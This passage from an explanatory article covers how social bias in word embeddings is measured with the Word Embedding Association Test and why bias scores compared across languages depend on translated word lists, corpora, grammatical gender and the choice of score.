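# Measuring Social Bias in Text Across Languages: How Far Its Size Depends on the Language and on the Corpus

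## What is being compared when languages are compared for bias

Computer models that learn from text learn which groups of people writers mention alongside which ideas. In English text, words for men appear in similar contexts to words for careers, and words for women in similar contexts to words for family. Researchers call such a pattern distributional bias, which is a difference, learned from word use, in how closely words for two social groups are associated with an idea. They usually measure it with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which needs only four short lists of words and a corpus, the body of text from which a model learns. Many researchers have therefore translated the lists and run the test in other languages.

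Bias scores differ between languages. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (Lauscher and Glavaš, 2019) translated a bias test from English into six other languages. On a scale from −2 to 2, the association of mathematics with men and the arts with women scored 1.30 in English, 0.46 in German and −0.88 in Turkish. Scores also differ in current language models. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compared eleven models in English and Mandarin Chinese. The average gender bias was 0.079 in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, while the average race bias was 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin, so neither language was more biased on both measures. The direction of the bias was more consistent than its size. Of fifteen pairs of scenarios, nine gave a bias in the same direction in both languages, three gave opposite directions and three gave none.

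A difference in bias scores between languages might come from the languages themselves, the attitudes of their speakers, the particular texts collected, or the test used to measure bias. Understanding how each of these could affect a score requires knowing how the score is calculated.

### From neighbouring words to numbers

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, which a program computes from the words that occur near it. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of *ongchoi*, a word borrowed from Cantonese. A reader who doesn't know the word but sees that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar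 sentences.

The simplest embedding is a list of counts. A program counts how often each other word appears near a given word, for example within four words on either side. In the textbook's counts from Wikipedia, *pie* occurs near *cherry* 442 times, *data* 8 times and *computer* twice, so on these three counts *cherry* is the list (442, 8, 2). For the same three words, *digital* is (5, 1683, 1670) and *information* is (5, 3982, 3325).

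To say how alike two lists are, researchers mostly use cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (length of v × length of w)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the lengths corrects for the larger counts of common words, so the cosine depends only on the proportions of the counts. It is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point opposite ways. *Information* has about twice the counts of *digital*, but in nearly the same proportions, so their cosine is 0.996. The cosine of *cherry* and *information* is 0.018.

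The embeddings used in practice are shorter, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers, and most come from a prediction task instead of a plain count. The word2vec program first gives every word random numbers, then reads through the corpus. When it reaches *apricot* in "tablespoon of apricot jam", it treats *jam* as a real neighbour and draws a few words at random, perhaps *Tolstoy* and *matrix*, as false ones. It estimates the probability that a word with numbers c is a real neighbour of a word with numbers w as 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w)), where c·w is the numerator of the cosine formula. It then adjusts the numbers to raise this probability for *jam* and lower it for *Tolstoy* and *matrix*. After enough text, words that share neighbours have similar numbers even if they seldom occur side by side.

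Comparisons between languages also often use GloVe and FastText. GloVe fits the numbers that represent each word to counts of how often words occur near each other in the whole corpus. FastText also uses pieces of a word's spelling, which helps in languages where a noun or verb has many forms and each form is rare.

An embedding picks up a social association the same way it picks up the link between apricots and jam, from the words that occur near each other. If *she* and *daughter* occur among words like *wedding* and *children* somewhat more often than *he* and *son* do, the adjustments made in training add up to an association between women and home, even if no sentence in the corpus states it. Jurafsky and Martin cite work in which gendered words were even more gendered in the embedding than in the text's own statistics. They also warn that training twice on the same corpus can give different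 numbers, because the starting values are random, and recommend averaging over several runs. A small difference between two languages may therefore be due only to this randomness if each has a single trained embedding.

### The test and its human model

The WEAT adapts a test for people, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In the IAT, a person sorts words or pictures into categories as fast as possible by pressing one of two keys (Ratliff and Smith, 2024, *The Implicit Association Test*). In the career version, male and career words share one key and female and family words share the other for one block of trials, and the pairing switches for another block. Someone who sorts faster under the first arrangement is scored as associating men with careers. For a group of people, psychologists often report the difference between the mean (log-transformed) response times in the two blocks, divided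 by their standard deviation.

Visitors to one research website have completed more than forty million IATs, but psychologists still disagree about what the score measures. Some see it as a hidden attitude, others see it as automatic behaviour, and others think it reflects a person's surroundings more than the person, partly because the same person's score changes between sittings.

In the WEAT, cosine similarity takes the place of reaction time. The researcher picks two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. Let X be career words (*salary*, *office*), Y family words (*home*, *parents*), A male words (*man*, *he*) and B female words (*woman*, *she*). Lists are safer than single words, since most words have several meanings. Each target word w then gets an association score:

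s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over all a in A − average of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means the word is closer to the male words. Caliskan and Lewis's *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition* illustrates the score with the word *home* in a simplified two-dimensional picture. The similarities of *home* are between 0.17 and 0.25 for three male words and between 0.70 and 0.80 for three female words, which gives a score of about −0.55.

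Two summary figures follow from the scores:

raw gap = average score of the words in X − average score of the words in Y

d = raw gap / standard deviation of the scores of all words in X and Y together

Suppose there are only two words in each target list. The career words score 0.06 and 0.04, the family words −0.03 and −0.05. The averages are 0.05 and −0.04, so the raw gap is 0.09. The average of all four scores is 0.005, and the four lie 0.055, 0.035, 0.035 and 0.055 away from it. Squaring these distances, averaging them and taking the root gives a spread of about 0.046, and d, the effect size, is about 1.95. (Software that divides by three instead of four when averaging the squares gives a spread of 0.053 and a d of 1.69, so it is worth checking which version a study used.)

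When the two lists are the same length, d cannot exceed 2. It reaches 2 if every career word has one score and every family word another, because the spread is then exactly half the gap. The toy case comes close to this maximum, even though the underlying similarities differ by less than a tenth, because d depends on how cleanly the lists separate as well as how far apart they are.

Which lists are called targets also matters a little. The original career test used the names of men and women as targets and the career and family words as attributes, the reverse of the arrangement here. Swapping the roles doesn't change the raw gap, which adds and subtracts the same four averages, but it does change the spread and therefore d.

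The last step is the permutation test, which gives a p-value. The researcher pools the target words, divides them again into two lists of equal size in every possible way, and counts how often the new division gives a bigger gap than the real one. Four words allow six divisions. In the toy case, none gives a bigger gap than the real division, but the real division is itself one of the six, so even a d of 1.95 could have arisen by chance. Two lists of eight words allow 12,870 divisions. According to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, the inventors of the WEAT approximated the test by drawing 100,000 random divisions, fitting a normal curve to the results and reading the p-value off its tail.

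This p-value concerns variation among words and does not measure how the score would vary with other speakers or texts. Establishing that two languages differ also requires testing the difference itself, because a significant result in one and an insignificant result in the other are not enough.

### The English results

Later comparisons start from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, in which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced the WEAT. They used an embedding that the makers of GloVe had already trained on about 840 billion words of web text, with 300 numbers for each word, and borrowed their word lists from published IATs. Every association they tested appeared in the embedding, from the harmless preference for flowers over insects to the association of African American names with unpleasant words. They repeated the tests with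 word2vec and a smaller corpus of news.

| Association tested | People (IAT), d | Web text (GloVe), d | News text (word2vec), d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics male, arts female | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
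| Science male, arts female | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

Caliskan and colleagues rule out concluding that the web is more sexist than its users because d is 1.81 for the text and 0.72 for the people. The two values have the same form, but their sizes can't be compared because the IAT's d is based on the spread of response times and the WEAT's on the spread between words.

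Both text columns are for English and use nearly the same lists, yet one race score falls by more than half and the age score vanishes. Caliskan and colleagues point to the size of the news corpus, about 100 billion words, in which many of the names are rare and their statistics noisy. That is plausible, although the algorithm changed along with the corpus. If the two columns had been labelled as different languages, a reader might easily have mistaken the drop for a cultural difference.

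For 50 occupations, how close the occupation's word was to female words in the embedding also correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States in 2015. So "bias" in this literature covers facts about who does which job as well as prejudice, and two languages could score differently because their speakers' labour markets differ.

Caliskan and colleagues tested associations only in English embeddings, but they remarked that the cultural history stored in words can vary between languages and gave a small demonstration with machine translation. Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she". At the time, Google Translate turned *O bir doktor* into "He is a doctor" and *O bir hemşire* into "She is a nurse". The Turkish sentences did not specify a gender, so the program chose English pronouns that matched stereotypes.

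### How languages mark gender

Turkish and English mark gender differently, which affects any test built on male and female words. *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* (Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser, 2016) uses a common division of languages into three kinds. In a genderless language, neither the nouns for people nor the pronouns show gender, so Turkish *öğrenci* means a student of either sex. Speakers can still express gender with words like "woman" or "father". In a natural-gender language, most nouns for people are neutral but the pronouns show gender, as when English *student* is followed by *he* or *she*. In a grammatical-gender language, every noun has a grammatical gender, which for people usually matches the person's sex, so German has *Student* for a man and *Studentin* for a woman.

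Grammatical gender applies to nouns for objects as well as people. Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues (2019), in *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions*, adopt a definition in which all nouns fall into classes, other words such as articles and adjectives agree with them, and the classes correlate with sex. The gender of a noun for an object is mostly arbitrary. In Spanish, a table is feminine (*la mesa*) and a desk is masculine (*el despacho*). Even a noun for a person can have a gender that doesn't match the person's sex, as with German *Mädchen* ("girl"), which is neuter.

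Not all languages fit these three groups. Gygax and colleagues use five. One is for languages like Norwegian and Dutch, whose nouns have gender classes although most words for people have a single form. Another is for languages like Basque, which are genderless apart from a few traces of gender. The grouping can affect a study's conclusion. If a researcher groups languages only by whether they have grammatical gender, English falls in the same group as Finnish, even though only English distinguishes *he* from *she*.

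### What "more biased" can mean

The claim that English is more biased than German may be about a model, a corpus, a population of speakers or a grammar, and each requires different evidence.

A claim about a model is the narrowest kind, and the only one that a WEAT score supports directly. An example is that career words lie closer to male words in one embedding than in another. The choice of algorithm alone can determine whether a bias appears. Using English Wikipedia as the corpus throughout, Lauscher and Glavaš measured a d of 1.16 with GloVe and −0.09 with fastText on one of the tests with European American and African American names. For a multilingual model, a single language model trained on text in many languages, the claim is that its behaviour changes with the language of the prompt. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a change between English and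 Swahili and attributes it to the different words that surround a term like "refugee" in each language's web text. That explanation is a claim about the corpus, and the change in behaviour does not by itself prove it, because a model that had seen far less Swahili might also answer differently.

A claim about a corpus should still hold when the algorithm changes. It should not be extended to everything written in the language, though this is an easy mistake to make. Lauscher and Glavaš took their low German scores as a sign that German texts are less biased than texts in other languages, but those scores came from the German Wikipedia.

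Finding out whether German speakers hold weaker stereotypes requires separate evidence from people. Caliskan and colleagues stress that web corpora do not represent any one population. Caliskan and Lewis note that even when the scores of texts and speakers agree, people may have absorbed the association from what they read or put it into the texts they wrote, and both probably happen.

A claim about grammar is that the rules of a language create the association, whatever its speakers believe. A feminine noun in Spanish, such as *mesa*, "table", shares its articles and adjective endings with *mujer*, "woman", so an algorithm that learns from neighbouring words may place the two close together. Stereotypes about women don't explain that association. For this reason, *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) treats grammatical gender and gender in meaning as separate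 directions in a Spanish embedding. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) compared the usual career and family test with a test on common object nouns sorted by grammatical gender, and found that the grammatical association was stronger.

All of these claims assume that the test stays the same when it is translated, but the word lists make that doubtful. The English male list for the mathematics test contains *he*, *him* and *his*, and the female list contains *she*, *her* and *hers*. Turkish uses *o* for both *he* and *she*, so a word-for-word translation puts the same pronoun in both lists. The pronoun then cancels out, and the score depends only on the remaining words.

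## Translating the word lists and running the test in each language

The words in the English lists are common, and most have one main meaning. Translations can easily lose both properties. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022), in *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, traced the origins of the lists for the two tests that don't involve social groups, which compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons. The pleasant and unpleasant lists came from words that college students in Ohio had rated for pleasantness. Students in Maryland and Illinois had 30 seconds to write down as many flowers, insects, instruments or weapons as they could. From these answers, the psychologists who designed the IAT picked 25 unambiguous words per list that they expected their own students to know.

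A correct translation can still spoil a word list. In Spanish, *blade* on the weapons list becomes *hoja*, which also has the neutral meaning "sheet of paper". *Fiddle* and *violin* both become *violín*, so the list of instruments loses a word.

### One set of lists in seven Wikipedias

To create their translated test, XWEAT, Lauscher and Glavaš machine-translated the English lists into German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish. A native speaker of each language, also fluent in English, then corrected the translations or replaced them with better words. When a translation was gendered, the list included both the masculine and feminine forms, which the speaker supplied. For example, *friend*, one of the pleasant words, became *Freund* and *Freundin* in German. Using only *Freund* would have given the German list a masculine word where the English list has a neutral one.

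Lauscher and Glavaš then looked up the lists in seven fastText embeddings, each trained on the Wikipedia of one language. Words that are too rare have no entry in an embedding, so a study needs a rule for missing words. They discarded a test when they could not find "more than 20% of words" from one of its lists. This could mean that at most a fifth of a list may be missing, so a list of eight words needs at least seven, or that more than a fifth must be present, so two are enough. They dropped four of the ten English tests, the three on race and one on young and old people's names, because American names are rare in other languages.

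Six tests remained. In the table, an asterisk marks a score that is not significant at the 5 percent level.

| Association tested (d) | English | German | Spanish | Italian | Croatian | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
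| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.87 | 1.85 |
| Mathematics male, arts female | 1.30 | 0.46* | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.72* | 0.59* | −0.88 |
| Science male, arts female | 1.30 | 0.05* | 1.16 | 0.10* | 0.13* | 0.37* | 1.72 |
| Physical illness long-term, mental illness short-term | 1.72 | 0.82* | 1.71 | 1.57 | −0.40* | 1.73 | 1.09* |
| Average | 1.56 | 0.92 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 0.97 |

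The paper gives the Turkish average as 0.88, but the six Turkish scores average 0.97. The printed averages for the other six columns match their scores, as does a second Turkish average covering only the first three tests, so the error is in either one of the last three Turkish scores or the 0.88 average itself. The error is small, but it affects the language with the most surprising results.

The career and family stereotype appears in all seven languages with similar scores, from 1.59 in German to 1.87 in Russian. However, Lauscher and Glavaš kept English first names such as *Paul* and *Lisa* in every language, because they were common enough to pass the missing-word rule. The Russian score therefore reflects how Russian Wikipedia writes about people with these names, few of whom are likely to be Russian. Russian uses the Cyrillic alphabet, so names in Latin letters probably occur mostly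 in foreign titles and references. The scores may be similar partly because the seven encyclopedias cover the same well-known Americans and Britons. This similarity is weak evidence that text in each language associates local men and women with career and family to the same degree.

The obvious alternative is to use local names. In *Bias at a Second Glance*, Wambsganss, Swamy and colleagues (2022) tested German models with male and female names from an earlier adaptation. For that adaptation, experts had looked up popular names in each country's census data. Wambsganss, Swamy and colleagues machine-translated the words that the adaptation lacked, and two native speakers corrected the translations. Local names better represent the people the test is meant to cover, but the test items are then no longer identical across languages. German and Italian names may differ in how common they are or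 which generation bears them, and these differences can also affect the score.

The tests without names vary far more. Mathematics scores range from 1.47 in Spanish to −0.88 in Turkish, where mathematics is closer to the female words than the arts are. But Turkish also has the highest science score, 1.72. The two Turkish scores differ by 2.60, more than any two languages in the table differ on a single test, even though both tests concern similar stereotypes and use the same embedding. Turkish Wikipedia is unlikely to associate mathematics strongly with women and physics strongly with men. The Turkish pronoun *o* doesn't distinguish men from women, so a few remaining words probably determine both scores.

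Pronouns may also have lowered the German scores, which are not statistically significant on either test that uses male and female words. German *sie* means "she", "they" and, with a capital letter, "you", so its position in an embedding reflects much text that is not about women. Lauscher and Glavaš expected a larger corpus to contain more bias. The German Wikipedia was the second largest of the seven, so they attributed the low German scores to the texts themselves. They also expected low scores in Turkish and Croatian, which had the smallest Wikipedias. Neither pronouns nor corpus size explains all the results. Spanish has the highest mathematics score even though *su* means both "his" and "her", and Turkish and Croatian score at least as high as English on career and family.

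### Words that do not carry over

Matthews, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Machine Learning Speaking My Language?*, recorded in detail which words failed in translation and why. Their team included speakers of Chinese, Spanish, English, Arabic, German, French, Farsi, Urdu and Wolof, a West African language. They used a test related to the WEAT, which computes a single direction in the embedding from male to female, using pairs such as *woman* and *man*, and then finds where the words for professions lie along it.

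Matthews and colleagues removed six of the ten pairs used in an earlier English study. They removed *she* and *he*, and *herself* and *himself*, because Wolof, Farsi and Urdu use the same word for both members of each pair. *Her* and *his* don't work in French and Spanish, where the possessive agrees with the thing owned, not the owner. Urdu and Arabic have no equivalents for *gal* and *guy*. *Female* and *male* can be nouns or adjectives in many languages, and the team saw no good way to choose typical local equivalents of *Mary* and *John*. They added *queen* and *king*, *wife* and *husband*, and *madam* and *sir*, for a total of seven pairs.

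The new pairs also had problems. *Husband* fell on the female side in all eight languages in which it occurred, possibly because writers mostly mention husbands in phrases like "her husband". French *fille* means both "girl" and "daughter", so two of the seven pairs share a word. German *Junge* ("boy") is also a surname and a form of the adjective "young", and it came out on the female side.

Words for professions caused further difficulties, and the team cut a list of 327 to 32, mainly to make translation manageable. Some words have several equivalents. An Urdu writer can put the English word *manager* in Latin letters, spell it in Urdu script or use an Urdu word. Wolof is mainly a spoken language without one fixed spelling, so the word for "father" can appear as *Baay* or *Bai*, and each spelling gets its own count. Other words have no equivalent in an embedding's vocabulary. "Astronomer"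 in Arabic is a two-word phrase, so a program that splits text at spaces records no occurrences of it. One possible remedy is to add the embedding's numbers for the two words, but the sum may not represent the meaning of the whole phrase.

Other words exist in a language but hardly occur in its corpus. The Wolof Wikipedia had 1,422 articles. Only two of the 32 words appeared in it, *nit* ("person") 1,401 times and *waykat* ("musician") five times. A program would still calculate a bias score for *waykat* from those five occurrences.

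Matthews and colleagues found many of these faults by counting how often each word occurred before computing any score. At first, all the German words had a count of zero because the program had converted the German Wikipedia to lower case, while the team's list kept the capital letters of German nouns. Without the counts, they might have blamed the German corpus.

A translator who supplies both gendered forms of a word also has to decide how much each should weigh. In the German Wikipedia, *Wissenschaftler*, a male scientist, had a slightly male score of −0.06. *Wissenschaftlerin*, a female scientist, had a strongly female score of 0.32. Their plain average is 0.13, which would make science a female profession. But the masculine form occurred 32,467 times and the feminine form 1,354 times. Weighting by these counts gives

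(−0.06 × 32,467 + 0.32 × 1,354) / (32,467 + 1,354) ≈ −0.04

so the choice of weights changes the sign. Matthews and colleagues recommend the weighted average, partly because it makes German, Spanish and Arabic resemble English and Farsi. Counting a rare form as much as a common one does seem wrong. Still, a similar pattern in every language is poor grounds for preferring a method when the purpose is to find out whether the languages differ.

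### Twenty-four languages and local additions

*Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023) extended the translated lists to 24 languages in a collection called WEATHub. The collection covers widely studied languages such as German and Spanish, as well as Tagalog, Telugu, Thai, two varieties of Kurdish and others that earlier comparisons had left out. It keeps the same six tests as XWEAT and omits the race tests, because their American categories mean little in most of these languages.

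Native speakers with at least some college education received the English words and their Google translations, grouped by test. They corrected the translations, added gendered forms and gave several translations where one was not enough. They also added five words of their own to each category. For example, the Greek speaker added anemone to the flowers, and the Danish speaker added chamomile and rose hip. Most languages had at least two annotators to check each other's work, but some had only one, so the word lists for those languages depend on one person's vocabulary.

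These additions can make the lists unequal in length. The original permutation test compares sums of association scores, which depend on list length. Suppose a translator supplies ten career words and eight family words, and every word scores 0.05. The sums are 0.50 and 0.40, although career and family words are equally close to the male words. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore compare averages, which are both 0.05. This change doesn't affect the p-value if every random division also has ten words in one list and eight in the other, because sums and averages then rank the divisions in the same order. It does affect the p-value if a program divides the words into equal halves. The effect size d already used averages, but with unequal lists it can slightly exceed 2.

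To see whether the annotators' work was worthwhile, Mukherjee and colleagues compared the annotators' translations with Google's, leaving out the local words and using the same gender for each translated word. The human translations gave larger effects more often. In Korean, they did so on all six tests in both fastText and BERT, a language model that computes a word's numbers through a series of layers.

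Mukherjee and colleagues take this as evidence that measuring bias properly requires human translation. The argument is sound for flowers and insects, because we have good reason to expect an effect there and mistranslating a flower's name would weaken it. The argument is less sound for gender, because nobody knows how large the Korean effect should be, so a larger score is not necessarily more accurate.

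In their German example, by contrast, a gender bias that was significant with Google's translations became insignificant with human translations, gendered forms and local words. The example shows that a finding of gender bias in German can depend on how researchers prepare the word lists, but not which of the three changes removed the effect, because they were all made at once.

Among the 24 languages, Chinese and Telugu often had significant scores in the expected direction, while Urdu, Tagalog and Russian mostly had weak ones. But Chinese and Japanese, which scored consistently high in the inner layers of a multilingual BERT model, had mixed or negative scores in fastText. A ranking of the languages would therefore depend heavily on the kind of embedding.

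WEATHub also includes new tests. Mukherjee and colleagues drafted English words for them, discussed the words with the annotators, and settled on ten per category. The multilingual model linked educated people with high-status words in Hindi, Italian, Telugu, Chinese and English, but showed the reverse in French, Punjabi and Turkish. It linked immigrants with disrespectful words in ten languages, including Spanish, Korean and Bengali, and with respectful words in English and Hindi. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that such scores may not match speakers' attitudes. A reversed score could equally come from one or two badly chosen words.

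The Thai results show how hard a reversed score is to interpret. On the flower and insect test, the multilingual model gave a d of 1.06, with flowers closer to the pleasant words, as expected. A model trained on Thai gave −0.63, with insects significantly closer to the pleasant words. Mukherjee and colleagues preferred the Thai model's result because they found in a web search that people in Thailand eat some insects as delicacies.

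If they are right, even a test that psychologists regard as universal changes its meaning between cultures. But they looked for the explanation after seeing the result, and their Thai annotator only partly supported it, describing insect-eating as common without connecting it to liking or disliking insects. The English insect list also includes the bedbug, the maggot and the cockroach. Another possible explanation is that BERT models handle this test badly. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño ran the original English lists on an English BERT model and got −0.1 in its next-to-last layer, compared with 1.7 from fastText. The low BERT score does not show that English speakers are indifferent between flowers and insects.

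### Lists that native speakers write themselves

Adding five local words still leaves a list that is mostly American. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño instead asked volunteers to write whole lists of 25 flowers, insects, instruments, weapons, pleasant things and unpleasant things that were common in their own culture. The task was hard enough that five of the fourteen people in a pilot study gave up. The main analysis used 82 sets of lists in nine languages. The researchers kept each volunteer's lists separate, so they could see how much the score depended on who had written the list.

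The table gives their results for flowers and insects in fastText embeddings of Wikipedia, for the five languages with at least five volunteers. The last column is a 95 percent interval that reflects the variation among volunteers' lists.

| Language | Volunteers' lists | Original or translated list, d | Volunteers' lists, median d | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
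| German | 24 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 to 1.4 |
| Spanish | 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Croatian | 12 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| Italian | 24 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

The German interval is wider than the range for the translated lists, which runs from 1.2 to 1.7. A researcher with one German list and one Italian list could find either language more biased, depending on who wrote the lists. English has the same problem. In an embedding of web text, three of the five lists written by American speakers gave effects compatible with no association.

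The volunteers' lists generally gave smaller effects than the translated ones, though the differences were not statistically significant. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better lists produce larger effects, because the translations would then be better than the lists native speakers wrote. The difference may instead come from how the lists were compiled, since the original English list, which needed no translation, also gave a larger effect than the lists by individual Americans. It combines many students' answers and psychologists have worked on it, while a volunteer's list is one person's work. Averaging over several volunteers should provide some of the stability of a combined list, and España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño found that languages generally lay closer together when they did so. In the table, however, the medians are further apart than the translated scores.

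Having many lists also kept them from accepting a false explanation. They suspected that a language might score higher if its pleasant words were much more frequent than its unpleasant ones. With one standard list for each of the nine languages, in web corpora of equal size, this difference in frequency appeared to explain about half the variation in effect size (R² = 0.493). When they added the 82 volunteers' lists, it explained almost nothing (R² = 0.001). Many comparisons between languages look for explanations the same way, with only one list per language.

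### Two lists for the same idea

The words that define a group or an idea in such tests are often called seed words. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 seed lists from 18 widely cited papers on bias and asked where the words came from. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences. Others took words from the corpus under study, dictionaries, census data or paid online workers. Researchers often gave no reason for their choice, and few compared one list with another.

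Antoniak and Mimno made that comparison in English, using the example of a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews connect women with unpleasant things more in one genre than in another. They trained embeddings on reviews of romances and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close several published lists of female words lay to the unpleasant words. One list began with *woman*, *girl* and *she*, another with *lady*, *nun* and *heroine*. The lists agreed fairly well in the romance reviews but gave very different results in the history and biography reviews. Some lists showed a clear difference between the genres and others showed none. Because the choice of list can change the result even within one language, a single translated list is weak evidence for a claim about two languages.

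Several features of a list can produce such disagreements. A list may include part of what it is supposed to measure. For example, a published list for domestic work includes *mom* and *mum*, which guarantees a link with women. A list may also include a word with a special connection to one group, such as *cancer* in the standard unpleasant list, which may appear more often alongside certain groups of people in some corpora. The words' frequency and part of speech also affect the score, and translation can change both.

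Lists that are too similar cause a different problem. Antoniak and Mimno scored each pair of lists from 0 to 1 for how far apart the two lists lay in the embedding's vocabulary. Career and family words scored 0.93. Two lists of surnames, meant to represent Black and white Americans, scored 0.05, partly because *Harris* and *Robinson* were on both. A test built on the surname lists has almost no contrast to measure. Translation can cause the same problem by giving words on different lists the same translation.

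### Building a list and noticing when it has failed

The experience of these studies suggests a procedure for anyone who wants to compare languages.

1. Define the idea that each list represents, and record where every word came from and why it is there.
2. Have at least two native speakers translate each list. Show them the whole category, so that they can tell which meaning of *blade* the list needs.
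3. Ask several other speakers to write lists of their own without seeing the translation.
4. Settle how to treat gendered forms, phrases and alternative spellings before seeing any scores, and apply the same rules to every language.
5. Count each word in each corpus. State the missing-word rule as a minimum number of words found, and publish the number found in every list.
6. When a word fails in one language, consider removing its counterparts in the others. Then rerun the English test with the shorter list. Matthews and colleagues did this and found no significant difference from the longer English lists, which is reassuring, although it cannot show that the shorter list works in Urdu.
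7. Report the score for every list, along with the spread between lists in the same language.

Some failures are visible in the lists and counts themselves, such as a word that appears on both sides of a comparison or a common noun with a count of zero. Others appear only in the scores. In the Chinese embedding of Matthews and colleagues, *father* and *son* fell on the female side. They found that their seven word pairs did not produce one clear direction for gender in Chinese, so the scores for Chinese professions were not trustworthy either. A score is also suspect if removing one word changes its sign, or if two lists for the same idea give very different scores.

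The flower and insect test is a useful check, despite the doubts about Thai, because a score near zero needs to be explained before anyone interprets a social bias measured in the same embedding. In the Wikipedia embedding of España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño, for example, the translated Arabic lists gave a d of 0.1, and 14 of their words were missing from the vocabulary. The one set of lists by an Arabic speaker gave 0.0, so the low score may be due to the embedding itself rather than the missing words. A low gender score from this embedding would therefore be poor evidence that Arabic texts contain little gender bias.

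## Choosing a score that means the same in every language

Even with good word lists, the amount of bias a researcher finds depends on the score. The raw gap and the effect size d can rank the same languages differently, and neither was originally meant for ranking. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) points out that the WEAT began as an indicator that associations known from the IAT also exist in word embeddings. Researchers only later used it to measure how biased an embedding is.

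### The raw gap depends on the embedding's scale

The toy case in the first section has a raw gap of 0.09 and a d of 1.95. Suppose an embedding for a second language has the same association scores divided by three. Its raw gap is 0.03, but its d is still 1.95 because the spread also shrinks to a third. The first embedding is therefore three times as biased as the second when measured by the raw gap, but equally biased when measured by d. The raw gap is the better measure if writers in the second language link careers to men less strongly. It is misleading if all similarities in the second embedding are simply closer together.

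One study compared gender prejudice in 45 languages by measuring how similar male and female words were to positive and negative words. It used fastText embeddings of Wikipedia and of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The raw gap in the table is how much more the female words lean towards positive words than the male words do, so a negative gap means that the male words have the more positive associations.

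| Embedding | Female, positive | Female, negative | Male, positive | Male, negative | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Wikipedia | 0.8837 | 0.8852 | 0.8780 | 0.8781 | −0.0014 |
| Chinese, Common Crawl | 0.1867 | 0.1820 | 0.1887 | 0.1787 | −0.0053 |
| English, Wikipedia | 0.2220 | 0.2137 | 0.2100 | 0.1936 | −0.0081 |
| English, Common Crawl | 0.1518 | 0.1454 | 0.1461 | 0.1383 | −0.0014 |

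The averages for the Chinese Wikipedia are all near 0.88, while those for every other Wikipedia lie between 0.16 and 0.29. The Chinese language alone can't explain the gap, because the Chinese averages from Common Crawl are near 0.18.

High similarities don't enlarge the raw gap, because the subtraction removes whatever the four averages have in common. They shrink it. Suppose that the numbers for each word combine a part shared by all words with a part of the word's own. The cosine of two words is then

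cosine = c + (1 − c) × cosine of the words' own parts

where c is the average similarity in the embedding. When c is 0.88, the words' own parts have a weight of only 0.12. When c is 0.2, they have a weight of 0.8, so the same difference in association produces a gap more than six times as large. Dividing each gap in the table by 1 − c gives −0.012 for the Chinese Wikipedia, −0.006 for Chinese Common Crawl, −0.010 for the English Wikipedia and −0.002 for English Common Crawl. The Chinese Wikipedia moves from a tie for the smallest gap to the largest. The correction is rough, since real embeddings are less tidy than this, but the uncorrected order is clearly unsafe.

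Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* that the largest association score any word can have depends on how far apart the male and female words lie in the embedding. An association of 0.05 may therefore be close to the maximum in one language and far below it in another.

An embedding with an unusual scale can also distort comparisons between groups of languages. Among the 16 languages that the researchers classed as genderless in the Wikipedia data, the standard deviation of the similarity between female and negative words is 0.168, but it falls to 0.023 without Chinese. With so much extra variation, a test could easily miss a real difference between groups.

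### What d measures instead

The effect size d removes differences in scale, but it depends on how much the scores vary within each list. Suppose the career words in the toy case score 0.10 and 0.00, and the family words 0.01 and −0.09. The averages are still 0.05 and −0.04 and the raw gap is still 0.09, but d falls from 1.95 to 1.34. Ambiguous translations can lower d in this way because they spread out the scores within a list. A low d may therefore mean that the association is weak or that the scores within a list vary widely.

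For lists of equal length, the relationship is simple. Let r be the raw gap divided by the typical spread of scores within a list. Then

d = r / √(1 + r²/4)

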